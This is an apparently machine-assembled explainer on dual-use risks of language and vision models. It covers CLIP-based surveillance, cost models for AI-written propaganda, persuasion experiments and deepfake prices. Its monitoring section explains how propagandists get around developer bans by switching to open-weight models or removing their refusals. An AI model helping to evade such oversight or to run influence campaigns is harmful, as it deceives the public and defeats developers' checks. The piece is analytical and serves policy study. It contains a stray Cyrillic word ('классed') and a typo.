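# Dual-use harms of general-purpose language and vision models: misinformation and automated surveillance

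## What makes a general-purpose model dual-use?

A general-purpose model is an AI system that can follow instructions to do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term for systems that produce text, images, audio and other kinds of data across many settings. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to draft letters, translate documents, summarise meetings, draw pictures and describe photographs.

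A capability is dual-use when it serves harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. Many ordinary tools are dual-use, but general-purpose models deserve separate attention because of the human skills they replace. Misleading a population used to require writers, translators and illustrators, and watching one required analysts to read letters and review footage. Models now do much of this work for the cost of computing time. This fall in the cost of skilled labour is a common cause of misinformation and automated surveillance, which otherwise look like unrelated problems.

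### How the models work

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers feed it a very large collection of writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

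A language model writes by picking a likely next token, appending it to the text, and repeating. Developers train the model further on instructions and good responses to them, so a user can type a request in ordinary language and get a useful answer.

Why should one predictor of text be good for so many jobs? Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, trace the idea to Frederick Jelinek's speech-recognition group in the 1970s and 1980s. To work out which sentence lay behind a recording, the group combined two quantities, the probability of the sentence as language and the probability of the recording given that sentence:

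p(sentence | recording) ∝ p(sentence) × p(recording | sentence)

The first factor does not depend on recordings, so an engineer could keep it and replace the second with one suited to translation or question answering. Most current systems do not compute the two factors separately, but a good model of language can still be reused for different tasks.

Many image generators work by diffusion. Developers take captioned pictures, add random noise to them in small steps, and train a network to estimate the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. A vision-language model takes a picture as input and produces text. Its image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words, so the user can ask what the picture shows.

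Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can log requests, refuse some and ban customers. Others publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see how they use it.

### CLIP, and categories made by typing

Older image classifiers recognised a fixed list of things. To add "forklift", somebody had to collect and label photographs of forklifts, then retrain the system. OpenAI's CLIP removed that step. It is now an old model, but researchers have continued to build on it, for example in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026).

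Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they built it. They gathered 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied each one. They then trained two networks side by side: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The measure of fit between picture vector *v* and caption vector *t* is their cosine similarity,

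cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Training proceeded in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of that size allows just over a billion pairings of a picture with a caption, and only 32,768 of them are real. Each round of training nudged both encoders so that similarity rose for the real pairs and fell for all the others. CLIP never had to produce a caption word by word, only to match whole captions to whole pictures, and that easier exercise turned out to be far more economical with computing power.

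The matching skill doubles as a classifier. Suppose a user wants to sort photographs into dogs, cars and planes. The user types the three names, usually inside a short sentence such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector *t*ₖ, the image encoder turns the photograph into *v*, and a formula converts the similarities into probabilities that sum to one, with *s* a scaling constant:

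p(k) = exp(s · cos(v, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(v, tⱼ))

CLIP chooses the option with the highest probability. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model has had no training examples prepared for the task. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP chose correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the previous zero-shot attempt. Its score equalled that of ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network trained on the test's own 1.28 million labelled pictures.

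The wording of the text descriptions affects how CLIP sorts images, in ways that a person doing the same job would find odd. "Boxer" might mean a dog or an athlete, so adding "a type of pet" to the description helps. CLIP did little better than guessing on some tasks that people find easy, such as judging how far away the nearest car is.

A more serious limitation is that CLIP always chooses a label from the list it receives, even if none fits. Radford and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies pictures from a department store and asks for the shoplifters. If the user enters the labels "shopper" and "shoplifter", CLIP assigns one of them to every customer without checking whether the photograph shows theft.

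Radford and colleagues did not expect CLIP to appeal much to people who wanted to recognise faces, since dedicated systems already did that better and CLIP's scores on surveillance tasks were uneven. They were worried about niche surveillance uses for which nobody had built a tool, because CLIP let users type a phrase describing what they wanted to find, without a labelled dataset or an engineer. The concern still applies, because later vision-language models also accept typed requests and are no longer restricted to a fixed list of answers.

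### Deception, error and watching

Definitions of dual use vary. The European Union's definition covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which leaves out most of what a propagandist or a police department might do with a chatbot. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language research as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended side effects, such as gender stereotypes in machine translation, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

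Intent is a reasonable test for propaganda but works less well for surveillance. Kaffee and colleagues distinguish "violence" from "sanction", meaning harm that those in power regard as justified, and aim their definition at violence. A strict reading could exempt a ministry that monitors critics under its own law, although their checklist includes a question about surveillance by governmental institutions. The simpler definition, a capability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, doesn't require deciding whose justification counts.

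Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. (Some writers, including Weidinger and colleagues, use "misinformation" only for the unintended kind.) An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions of a target audience, and it need not contain any false statements. In 2017, automated submissions flooded a United States government consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike. Each comment might have passed as a sincere opinion, but together they gave a false impression of how many people held it. Weidinger and colleagues thought that such false majorities were arguably the biggest disinformation risk from language models.

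A model can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. Training rewards likely text, and likely text is often false. After reading that Leila owns a car and Max owns a cat, a model may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which resembles what it read but has no basis in it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore treat a model's own errors and its malicious use as separate risk areas. Better accuracy reduces errors but does little to prevent malicious use, since propagandists also benefit from a model that gets details such as place names right. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

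Automated surveillance is the use of machines to collect, sort or interpret information about people when the work would otherwise need a human analyst. It includes software that analyzes camera footage and reports that a man in a red coat returned on Tuesday, but not a camera that only records.

### The same request from two people

Suppose a blind man points his phone at the entrance of his building and asks a vision-language model who is standing there, what they are doing and what the notice on the door says. His landlord, who wants to know which tenants have overnight guests, gives the same model a still from the lobby camera and asks the same questions. The model needs the same skills to answer both of them. Radford and colleagues make this point about reading text in images, which can power a screen reader, make old documents searchable or record number plates.

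The benefit to blind users is real but uneven. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP and found an average accuracy of 51.5% on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people, against 66.5% on pictures from the web. The blind man suffers the consequences of a wrong description himself, but when the landlord gets one, the tenant suffers them.

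Translation is a second case in which a legitimate user and a harmful one can make the same request. An editor pastes in a Russian article and asks for fluent American English that does not read like a translation. An influence operation makes the identical request for a Russian article written by its own staff, then publishes the result on the website of a fake local newspaper. The translation may be accurate throughout, since the deception is in the newspaper's false identity, which the model has no part in creating.

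A fact-checker with ten thousand social-media posts can ask a language model to pick out those claiming that a vaccine causes infertility, and get a list of claims to investigate. A security bureau with the same posts can ask for those that criticise the governor, keep the column of names, and get a list of people. Weidinger and colleagues describe this overlap. Language models need only a few examples to classify text well, and the method that by 2020 was already finding up to 95% of the hate speech removed by social networks can also find dissent.

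The wording of the request shows any sign of misuse only in the last of the three pairs, and a careful analyst could hide that sign by asking for posts "about the governor" and sorting them by tone afterwards. A developer who inspects requests one at a time will therefore miss much of the misuse. The journal TMLR similarly notes in its ethics guidelines that most papers concern general-purpose methods, while ethical problems are easier to see in a deployed application such as a surveillance system.

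### Early warnings

Developers worried about deceptive text before language models were good at producing it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only a much smaller version, citing the risk that people would use the full one to generate misleading content in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's text is poor by present standards, and the episode mattered mostly as a precedent, because laboratories then had to justify when they released a model and how much of it they released.

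The 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out 21 risks in six areas. It listed both cheaper disinformation and illegitimate surveillance and censorship as malicious uses. The researchers, writing before ChatGPT, классed these two risks as "anticipated" rather than "observed". They also noted disagreement about the disinformation risk, since some people expected that hiring humans to write it would remain cheaper. The taxonomy did not cover models that combine language with vision, so warnings about pictures and video came from elsewhere, mainly from the people building the systems.

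Radford and colleagues had already included a section on surveillance in the CLIP paper. In *MERLOT RESERVE*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) gave "dual use" its own heading. Their model learned from the frames, sound and subtitles of 20 million YouTube videos. They hoped that such models might one day assist people with low vision or hearing loss, but they named fake content and surveillance as undesirable applications. They reported that the model was poor at recognising individuals but might still summarise surveillance footage or flag an activity of interest without identifying anyone. They suspected that it would do this badly, because it had learned from the eventful clips people post to YouTube and security footage is mostly uneventful, but they could not prove it. They released the model for research use only.

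Conferences have included the same two concerns in their checklists for authors. NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist that prompted authors to consider the negative effects of their work and gave "disinformation or surveillance" as examples of malicious or unintended use. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language technology, lists disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance in its own checklist.

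Whether researchers took much notice is harder to say. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology between April and June 2022. Of their respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse, the largest group, 31.8%, said they did nothing. Manipulation, oppression and surveillance were among the harms they named most often. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the questionnaire, nearly all of them in Europe or North America, and people who already cared about the subject were presumably more likely to finish. If so, the field as a whole was probably less attentive than these figures suggest. (One respondent left the comment "Please don't ruin science.")

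Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to draw up a checklist, which includes questions about whether a piece of work can be used for surveillance and whether it can be used to spread disinformation or polarise people. These questions are useful for a narrow tool, but for a general-purpose model the answer to both is always yes. A reviewer would learn more by asking how much cheaper or easier the model makes the harmful job compared with existing methods.

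## How much cheaper do models make misleading text and images?

A propagandist who needs ten thousand social-media posts can pay people to write them or to check posts written by a language model. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates which is cheaper, a question on which researchers had mostly disagreed.

### The cost of one usable post

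Suppose a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *h* posts in that hour, so each post costs w/h. Now give her a model's drafts to check instead. If she checks *a* times faster than she writes, one check costs w/(ah), and generating the draft costs a further *c*. Some drafts are no good. If a share *p* of them is usable, she has to go through 1/p drafts, on average, to find one worth posting. A usable AI post therefore costs

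(c + w/(ah)) / p

The model is worth using when this comes to less than w/h. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even share:

p = 1/a + ch/w

When generating a draft costs a fraction of a cent, it adds almost nothing to the total cost. Someone who checes drafts five times faster than she writes then needs only about one usable draft in five to break even with writing the text herself.

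In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a writer earns $10 an hour, writes five posts an hour, and can check an AI draft five times as fast as writing a post. A human-written post then costs $2.00, and checking a draft costs 40 cents. If 80% of the drafts are usable, each usable AI post costs about 50 cents. If only 25% are usable, it costs about $1.60, and below 20% the human writer is cheaper.

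The generation cost has changed most since Musser wrote. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed up to ten times that for a propagandist running a model on rented or purchased machines, and used an average of roughly one cent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80%, while Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* lists the next version, GPT-6 Luna, at a still lower 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million of output. At that rate a 200-token instruction and a 40-token post cost $0.00004, or 25,000 drafts for a dollar. The same draft from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, costs about a third of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025)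 estimated that the price of a given level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold each year.

None of this matters much to the propagandist in the example, as long as she reads every draft:

| How the post is made | A draft costs 1 cent (2023) | A draft costs 0.004 cents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| A model drafts, a person checks, 25% usable | $1.64 | $1.60 |
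| A model drafts, a person checks, 80% usable | $0.51 | $0.50 |
| A model drafts, nobody checks, 80% usable | $0.0125 | $0.00005 |

The price of a draft fell 250-fold between the two columns. This saves about one cent per post if a person still checks each one, while removing the checker saves nearly 50 cents per post.

The bad fifth of the drafts then goes out with the rest. Operators who only want to bury a hashtag in noise may not mind. Operators posing as a group of worried parents probably do. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock refusal messages in early 2023, which anybody reading the drafts would have caught. A second model can check the drafts instead. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, ten checks of one draft, each with 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens, cost less than a tenth of a cent. It is less clear whether a model will spot what a hostile reader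 would.

### Musser's estimates

Musser had little data for estimating these variables. For wages, he used job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company known for running fake American accounts, an older estimate of its payroll, and a journalist's report of being offered work at a similar outfit called Cyber Front Z. These gave a range of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Staff seem to have produced between 5 and 25 posts an hour. The best evidence on checking speed came from programmers accepting or rejecting suggested code. That task is not much like trolling, so he used a wide range, from 2 to 10 times the speed of writing. He then drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and looked at the spread of results.

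A human post cost 44 cents on average. The model broke even when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with 95% of the results falling between 12% and 51%. When the formula is averaged over his ranges, the cost of checking drafts accounts for about 20 of those percentage points and the cost of generating them for about 4. At present token prices the 4 points disappear, and the threshold drops to about 20%.

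Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could save up to 70% of the cost of writing. For a campaign of ten million posts, he expected a saving of about $3 million if 75% of the model's drafts were usable, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Using data published by Twitter, he found that accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than ten million times, some of them already with heavy automation. Three million dollars over a campaign that long is not a large sum for a government, but it would matter more to a private firm that sells influence by the contract.

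### Monitoring, and the open-weight alternative

A developer who sells access to a model can look for misuse and close accounts. In Musser's cost model, if the developer catches the propagandist with probability λ on each draft, and getting around a ban takes *P* dollars' worth of staff time, each draft costs an extra *P*λ on average. Musser assumed that getting around a ban takes between half an hour and two hours of work, which he thought was perhaps generous to the developers.

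A propagandist with no other model to use will go back to human writers if bans are frequent enough. Musser estimated that a detection chance of about 4% per draft would bring this about if 75% of the model's drafts are usable. Below 0.1%, bans make almost no difference. In a plain-language summary for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he worked, he wrote that a 10% detection rate would be extremely hard to reach in practice.

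Open-weight models undo most of this, because no developer can see what a downloaded model is writing. Let p₁ be the usable share for the monitored model and p₂ the lower share for the open one. The propagandist switches once

Pλ > (c + w/(ah)) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The right-hand side is the cost of one checked draft multiplied by the monitored model's percentage advantage. In the running example, suppose that 80% of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 72% of the open model's are. A post from the open model then costs about 56 cents instead of 50. Monitoring can therefore add at most six cents to the cost of a post, however good the detection becomes, whereas it could add $1.50 if there were no open model.

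Musser's figures for a ten-million-post campaign show the same collapse. With no open alternative, perfect monitoring could impose costs of up to about $3.5 million. If both models are usable more than half the time and the open one is 90% as good, the most it can impose is under $250,000. (He also gives $740,000 for a pair of models at 75% and 70%, which is hard to reconcile with his own formula. Averaged across his ranges, it yields about $100,000.)

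He thought in 2023 that the best models were mostly private. The gap between private and open models has since become fairly small for this kind of work. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. For short posts, a year's lag probably has little effect on how many drafts are usable.

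Musser assumed that a propagandist could fine-tune an open model, meaning train it further on examples of the task, for $600. Compared with using an equally good monitored model with a 0.1% detection rate, this saves money only after about 130,000 posts, so a very small campaign might as well use the commercial service and accept the bans. Training a model from scratch, at the $4.6 million he took as the cost of GPT-3, saves money only after about 410 million posts. Governments therefore had little financial reason to build secret propaganda models when they could download an open one.

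### What changes besides the price

Musser's calculation treats a model's post and a paid writer's post as equal in quality once someone has approved them, but in some respects the model's post is better.

Researchers who study influence operations often examine the actors behind a campaign, the techniques they use and the content of their messages. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) used this framework to predict what language models would change. They expected more actors, because lower costs would let in people who could not afford to hire writers. One researcher had already fine-tuned a public model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health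 insurance programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Goldstein and colleagues also expected more of this work to go to hired marketing firms, which are hard to screen out because they have legitimate reasons to hold an account with an AI company.

The report puts both scale and new tactics under behaviour. A human staff can write one article and perhaps a second version for older readers, but a model can write a version for every combination of age, region and occupation. It can also hold a conversation. The report also describes an experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered the model's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no difference on others.

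Models change the content of campaigns partly by making it harder to detect. Campaigns used to give themselves away by pasting the same text into hundreds of accounts, a habit known as copypasta. Inside Syria Media Center, a news site run by Russian military intelligence, was exposed after an outside editor noticed that its invented journalists were plagiarising each other. A model writes something new each time at no extra cost. It also avoids the stilted phrases and mistranslated idioms that have exposed foreign operations, at least in languages well represented in its training data. Checking the drafts complicates the cost formula, because a propagandist who can't read Portuguese must hire a speaker or trust another model to check Portuguese text.

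Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested that second option on a small scale at King's College London. He took four models small enough to run locally, including the Gemini Nano model built into Google's Chrome browser, and wrote eight personas for them. Each was a few lines long and set an ideology, style, tone and general attitude, such as "far right, aggressive, sarcastic". Using these personas, the models replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They answered either the original post or the comment that had persuaded the poster. A copy of Qwen3, one of the four models, then graded the replies.

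*AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025) reports that models assigned personas produced 11,520 replies with no refusals, all on a powerful laptop. The median scores for keeping to the persona were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. When far-left and far-right personas answered the original post, 42% to 64% of their replies were marked as extreme, depending on the model. That share rose to between 69% and 85% when they had a counter-argument to rebut.

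The high marks are weak evidence of quality, because the model that gave them had written a quarter of the replies itself and no human checked its marking. The absence of refusals is also less alarming than it sounds, since the models were asked for opinions on ordinary debating topics, not for fabricated reports of atrocities. They often missed the requested length as well. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, and only 3% to 25% of the replies to original posts, depending on the model, came within a fifth of that. He did not post any of the replies, so the experiment cannot show whether readers would have noticed that models wrote them. But he did get both jobs in the cost formula, drafting and checking, done without staff and without any company being able to monitor the work.

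### Pictures, voices and video

Faking a photograph used to require source pictures with matching light and angles, and someone with years of practice at combining them. Software that generates images from captions dates from about 2015, and its first results were tiny and blurred. By 2022, a user could request an oil painting of a raccoon in a top hat, as Goldstein and colleagues illustrate. Images that pass as real photographs came a little later. A December 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults recognised roughly 71% of pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-generated. With image models from 2025 onwards, their success rate fell to 54%, which is close to guessing.

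OpenAI charges developers $30 per million tokens of output for its newest image models. The number of tokens depends on the picture's size and quality, and a picture that takes 5,000 tokens costs 15 cents. The cost formula still works for images, although, as Musser points out, "checking" a picture may include retouching by a designer. Suppose a designer earns $30 an hour and needs two hours to make a fake photograph by hand, at a cost of $60. If prompting and retouching take her ten minutes per draft and half the drafts are usable, the cost falls to $10.30, including 30 cents for the image model.

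Copying a voice once took a good impressionist or hours of studio recordings. Current tools need only a short clip, which is publicly available for any politician. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, said it had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Live conversation is also cheap. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its voice service, or $3 an hour, plus the fees for the model behind it. That price doesn't cover imitating a particular person, but the human caller in the earlier example costs $10 an hour and can hold only one conversation at a time. Nobody can check a sentence in a live call before the listener hears it, so automated live calls run without review.

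Making a face-swapped video in the late 2010s took many pictures of the target, a powerful graphics card and days of computing. In October 2025 OpenAI began selling access to its Sora 2 video model from 10 cents a second, or a dollar for a ten-second clip. Checking has not become cheaper as quickly. A reviewer can skim a post in two seconds but has to watch a clip at least once, because a six-fingered hand in a single frame may be enough to discredit it.

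The context that makes a fake believable also remains hard to fabricate. A video of a minister taking a bribe has to fit with where the minister was that day, and people will ask who filmed it and why there is no second recording. Because famous targets attract this scrutiny, a cheap tool is more useful for something like a fake picture of an unnamed flooded street, which very few people will check.

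Low prices do not guarantee that propagandists will adopt a technique. With faked images and video, ease of use seems to have mattered more than capability. Some analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes in 2018. Musser observed that faked images and video remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and that AI images became common in disinformation only after text-to-image tools made them easy to produce.

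### Was content ever the expensive part?

In its summary of the work by Goldstein and colleagues, OpenAI listed four things an AI-assisted influence operation needs: a model has to exist, the propagandist needs access to it, the output has to reach people, and it has to affect them. Sceptics say propagandists' main difficulty was always reaching people, which cheaper writing doesn't solve. Musser concedes part of this, noting that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it.

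How much the objection matters depends on the cost of distribution. If distributing a post costs $5, the human campaign in the running example costs $7.00 a post and the AI-assisted one $5.50, so the saving shrinks from 75% to 21%. If distribution costs 5 cents a post, the saving is still 73%.

The evidence points to the lower figure for one part of distribution, account verification. Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and sellers offer numbers that can receive one. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have built an index of the prices. A verification costs an average of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. Prices are much higher in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek,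 one of the researchers, said in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). If an account costs 10 cents and lasts for twenty posts, it adds half a cent to the cost of each post.

Fake popularity is even cheaper. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test in which NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga bought engagement on seven platforms in late 2025. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that about 252 euros bought more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 fake accounts, and that four weeks later most of the platforms had left the majority in place.

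These prices cover accounts and the appearance of an audience, but not actual readers. The sceptics have a stronger case on this point than the price lists suggest, because an account that real people follow takes months of believable activity to build, and money alone doesn't speed that up much. But much of that activity is writing profiles, small talk and replies to strangers, and Olejnik's personas generated this kind of text on a laptop.

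Models therefore save the most money when a campaign needs many different texts and already knows where to send them, such as to a public consultation or to 7,132 legislators. At the prices in the example, a model saves only $1.50 on a one-sentence false claim, even if a celebrity repeats it to ten million followers.

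## Does AI-made propaganda change what people believe?

Musser's calculation counts a post as usable once someone approves it, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Researchers have studied persuasion mostly through survey experiments. They show some people a persuasive text or conversation, show others nothing or something irrelevant, and ask both groups how far they agree with a statement. The effect is the difference in agreement between the groups.

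Experiments measure persuasion in two ways. Some report the percentage of people who agree with the propagandist, so a 10-point effect means that ten more people in every hundred agree. Others average everyone's answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where a 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved slightly toward agreement but nobody changed sides.

### Articles

The first test against real propaganda used GPT-3, a now very old OpenAI model. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, and generated three new versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles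 on two of the six topics. Their opinions on the other four, given without reading anything, served as the comparison.

Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the point, and excluding them raised its figure to 45.6%, which was no longer reliably different from the figure for the real propaganda. In Musser's formula, 16 good drafts out of 18 is a usable share of 89%, far above the share of about 25% at which a model paid for itself.

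Goldstein and colleagues also report 52.7% agreement, higher than for the human propaganda, when they improved the instructions and kept the best of the three articles on each topic. However, they chose the best articles using the survey results, which a propagandist would not have before publishing.

The jump of about 20 points needs some care. One of the six claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Most Americans had probably never thought about this, and a person who has just read an article asserting it has little reason to answer otherwise. The researchers also told everyone afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources, so they could not measure how long the effect would have lasted. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could write propaganda about as well as the professionals. It is weaker evidence that either could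 shift a settled opinion. (A later survey using articles from a Russian-backed website also found no loss of persuasiveness after the site adopted AI, as Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports.)

On familiar issues, the difference between AI and human text is small. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, British volunteers wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then received an AI version that they could edit until it reflected their view. They left it unedited 77% of the time. Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with the propositions discussed before and after reading some of these paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own. This advantage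 was 2.87 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant when it had barely changed this. AI versions generally made writers seem more confident and much better informed.

### Conversations

Models are more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. By these figures, the messages moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so part of the gain may come from spending longer on the subject.

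The researchers then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Tailoring the argument to the individual added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, a small effect for an ability that many warnings about AI propaganda mention. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence did more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive.

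Extra training for persuasion also worked well on open-weight models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the first model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same without any developer seeing the conversations, but would need many past conversations with measured results (the researchers had 56,283).

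*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. British volunteers had live text conversations with one or the other, without being told which, and rated their agreement with one of ten policy statements before and after. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The better human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

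| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages containing more factual claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

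Limiting the AI's length and speed worked better. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers roughly matched the AI to the debaters on both, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much material it can present, and typed conversation suits that very well. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages. A campaign's staff could normally paste in prepared answers, so the gap might be narrower in practice.

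Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared language models with campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. For the first of two studies, they recruited 12,988 people in August 2025. Some chatted with one of four models about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of tuition at state colleges. Others watched a human advocate make the case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On a yes-or-no measure of support, the average effect was 20.3 percentage points for the models and 13.5 for the video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. The models also had a larger effect on the minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, but a technical fault had left that video blank, so the human figure comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples.

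The earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent advantage for the chatbots. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary short advertisements. Better models could explain the change in the 2026 comparison, but the chatbots also wrote more. The median conversation contained 281 words from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 614 from the chatbots in the 2026 comparison.

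Conversations with AI can also change how people say they will vote. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes experiments around the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which short AI conversations shifted people's preferences between candidates. The shift was smaller when the researchers told the models to avoid factual claims.

### Do the claims have to be true?

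If persuasion depends on the number of factual claims, their accuracy matters. In the experiments reported in *Science*, a model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. One plausible reason is that a model asked for 25 supporting facts runs out of accurate ones.

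The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That test was fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the whole set of conversations, where inaccurate claims made no visible difference to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Making more claims does not always help either. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instruction and found no overall benefit, and for GPT-4.1 it reduced the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

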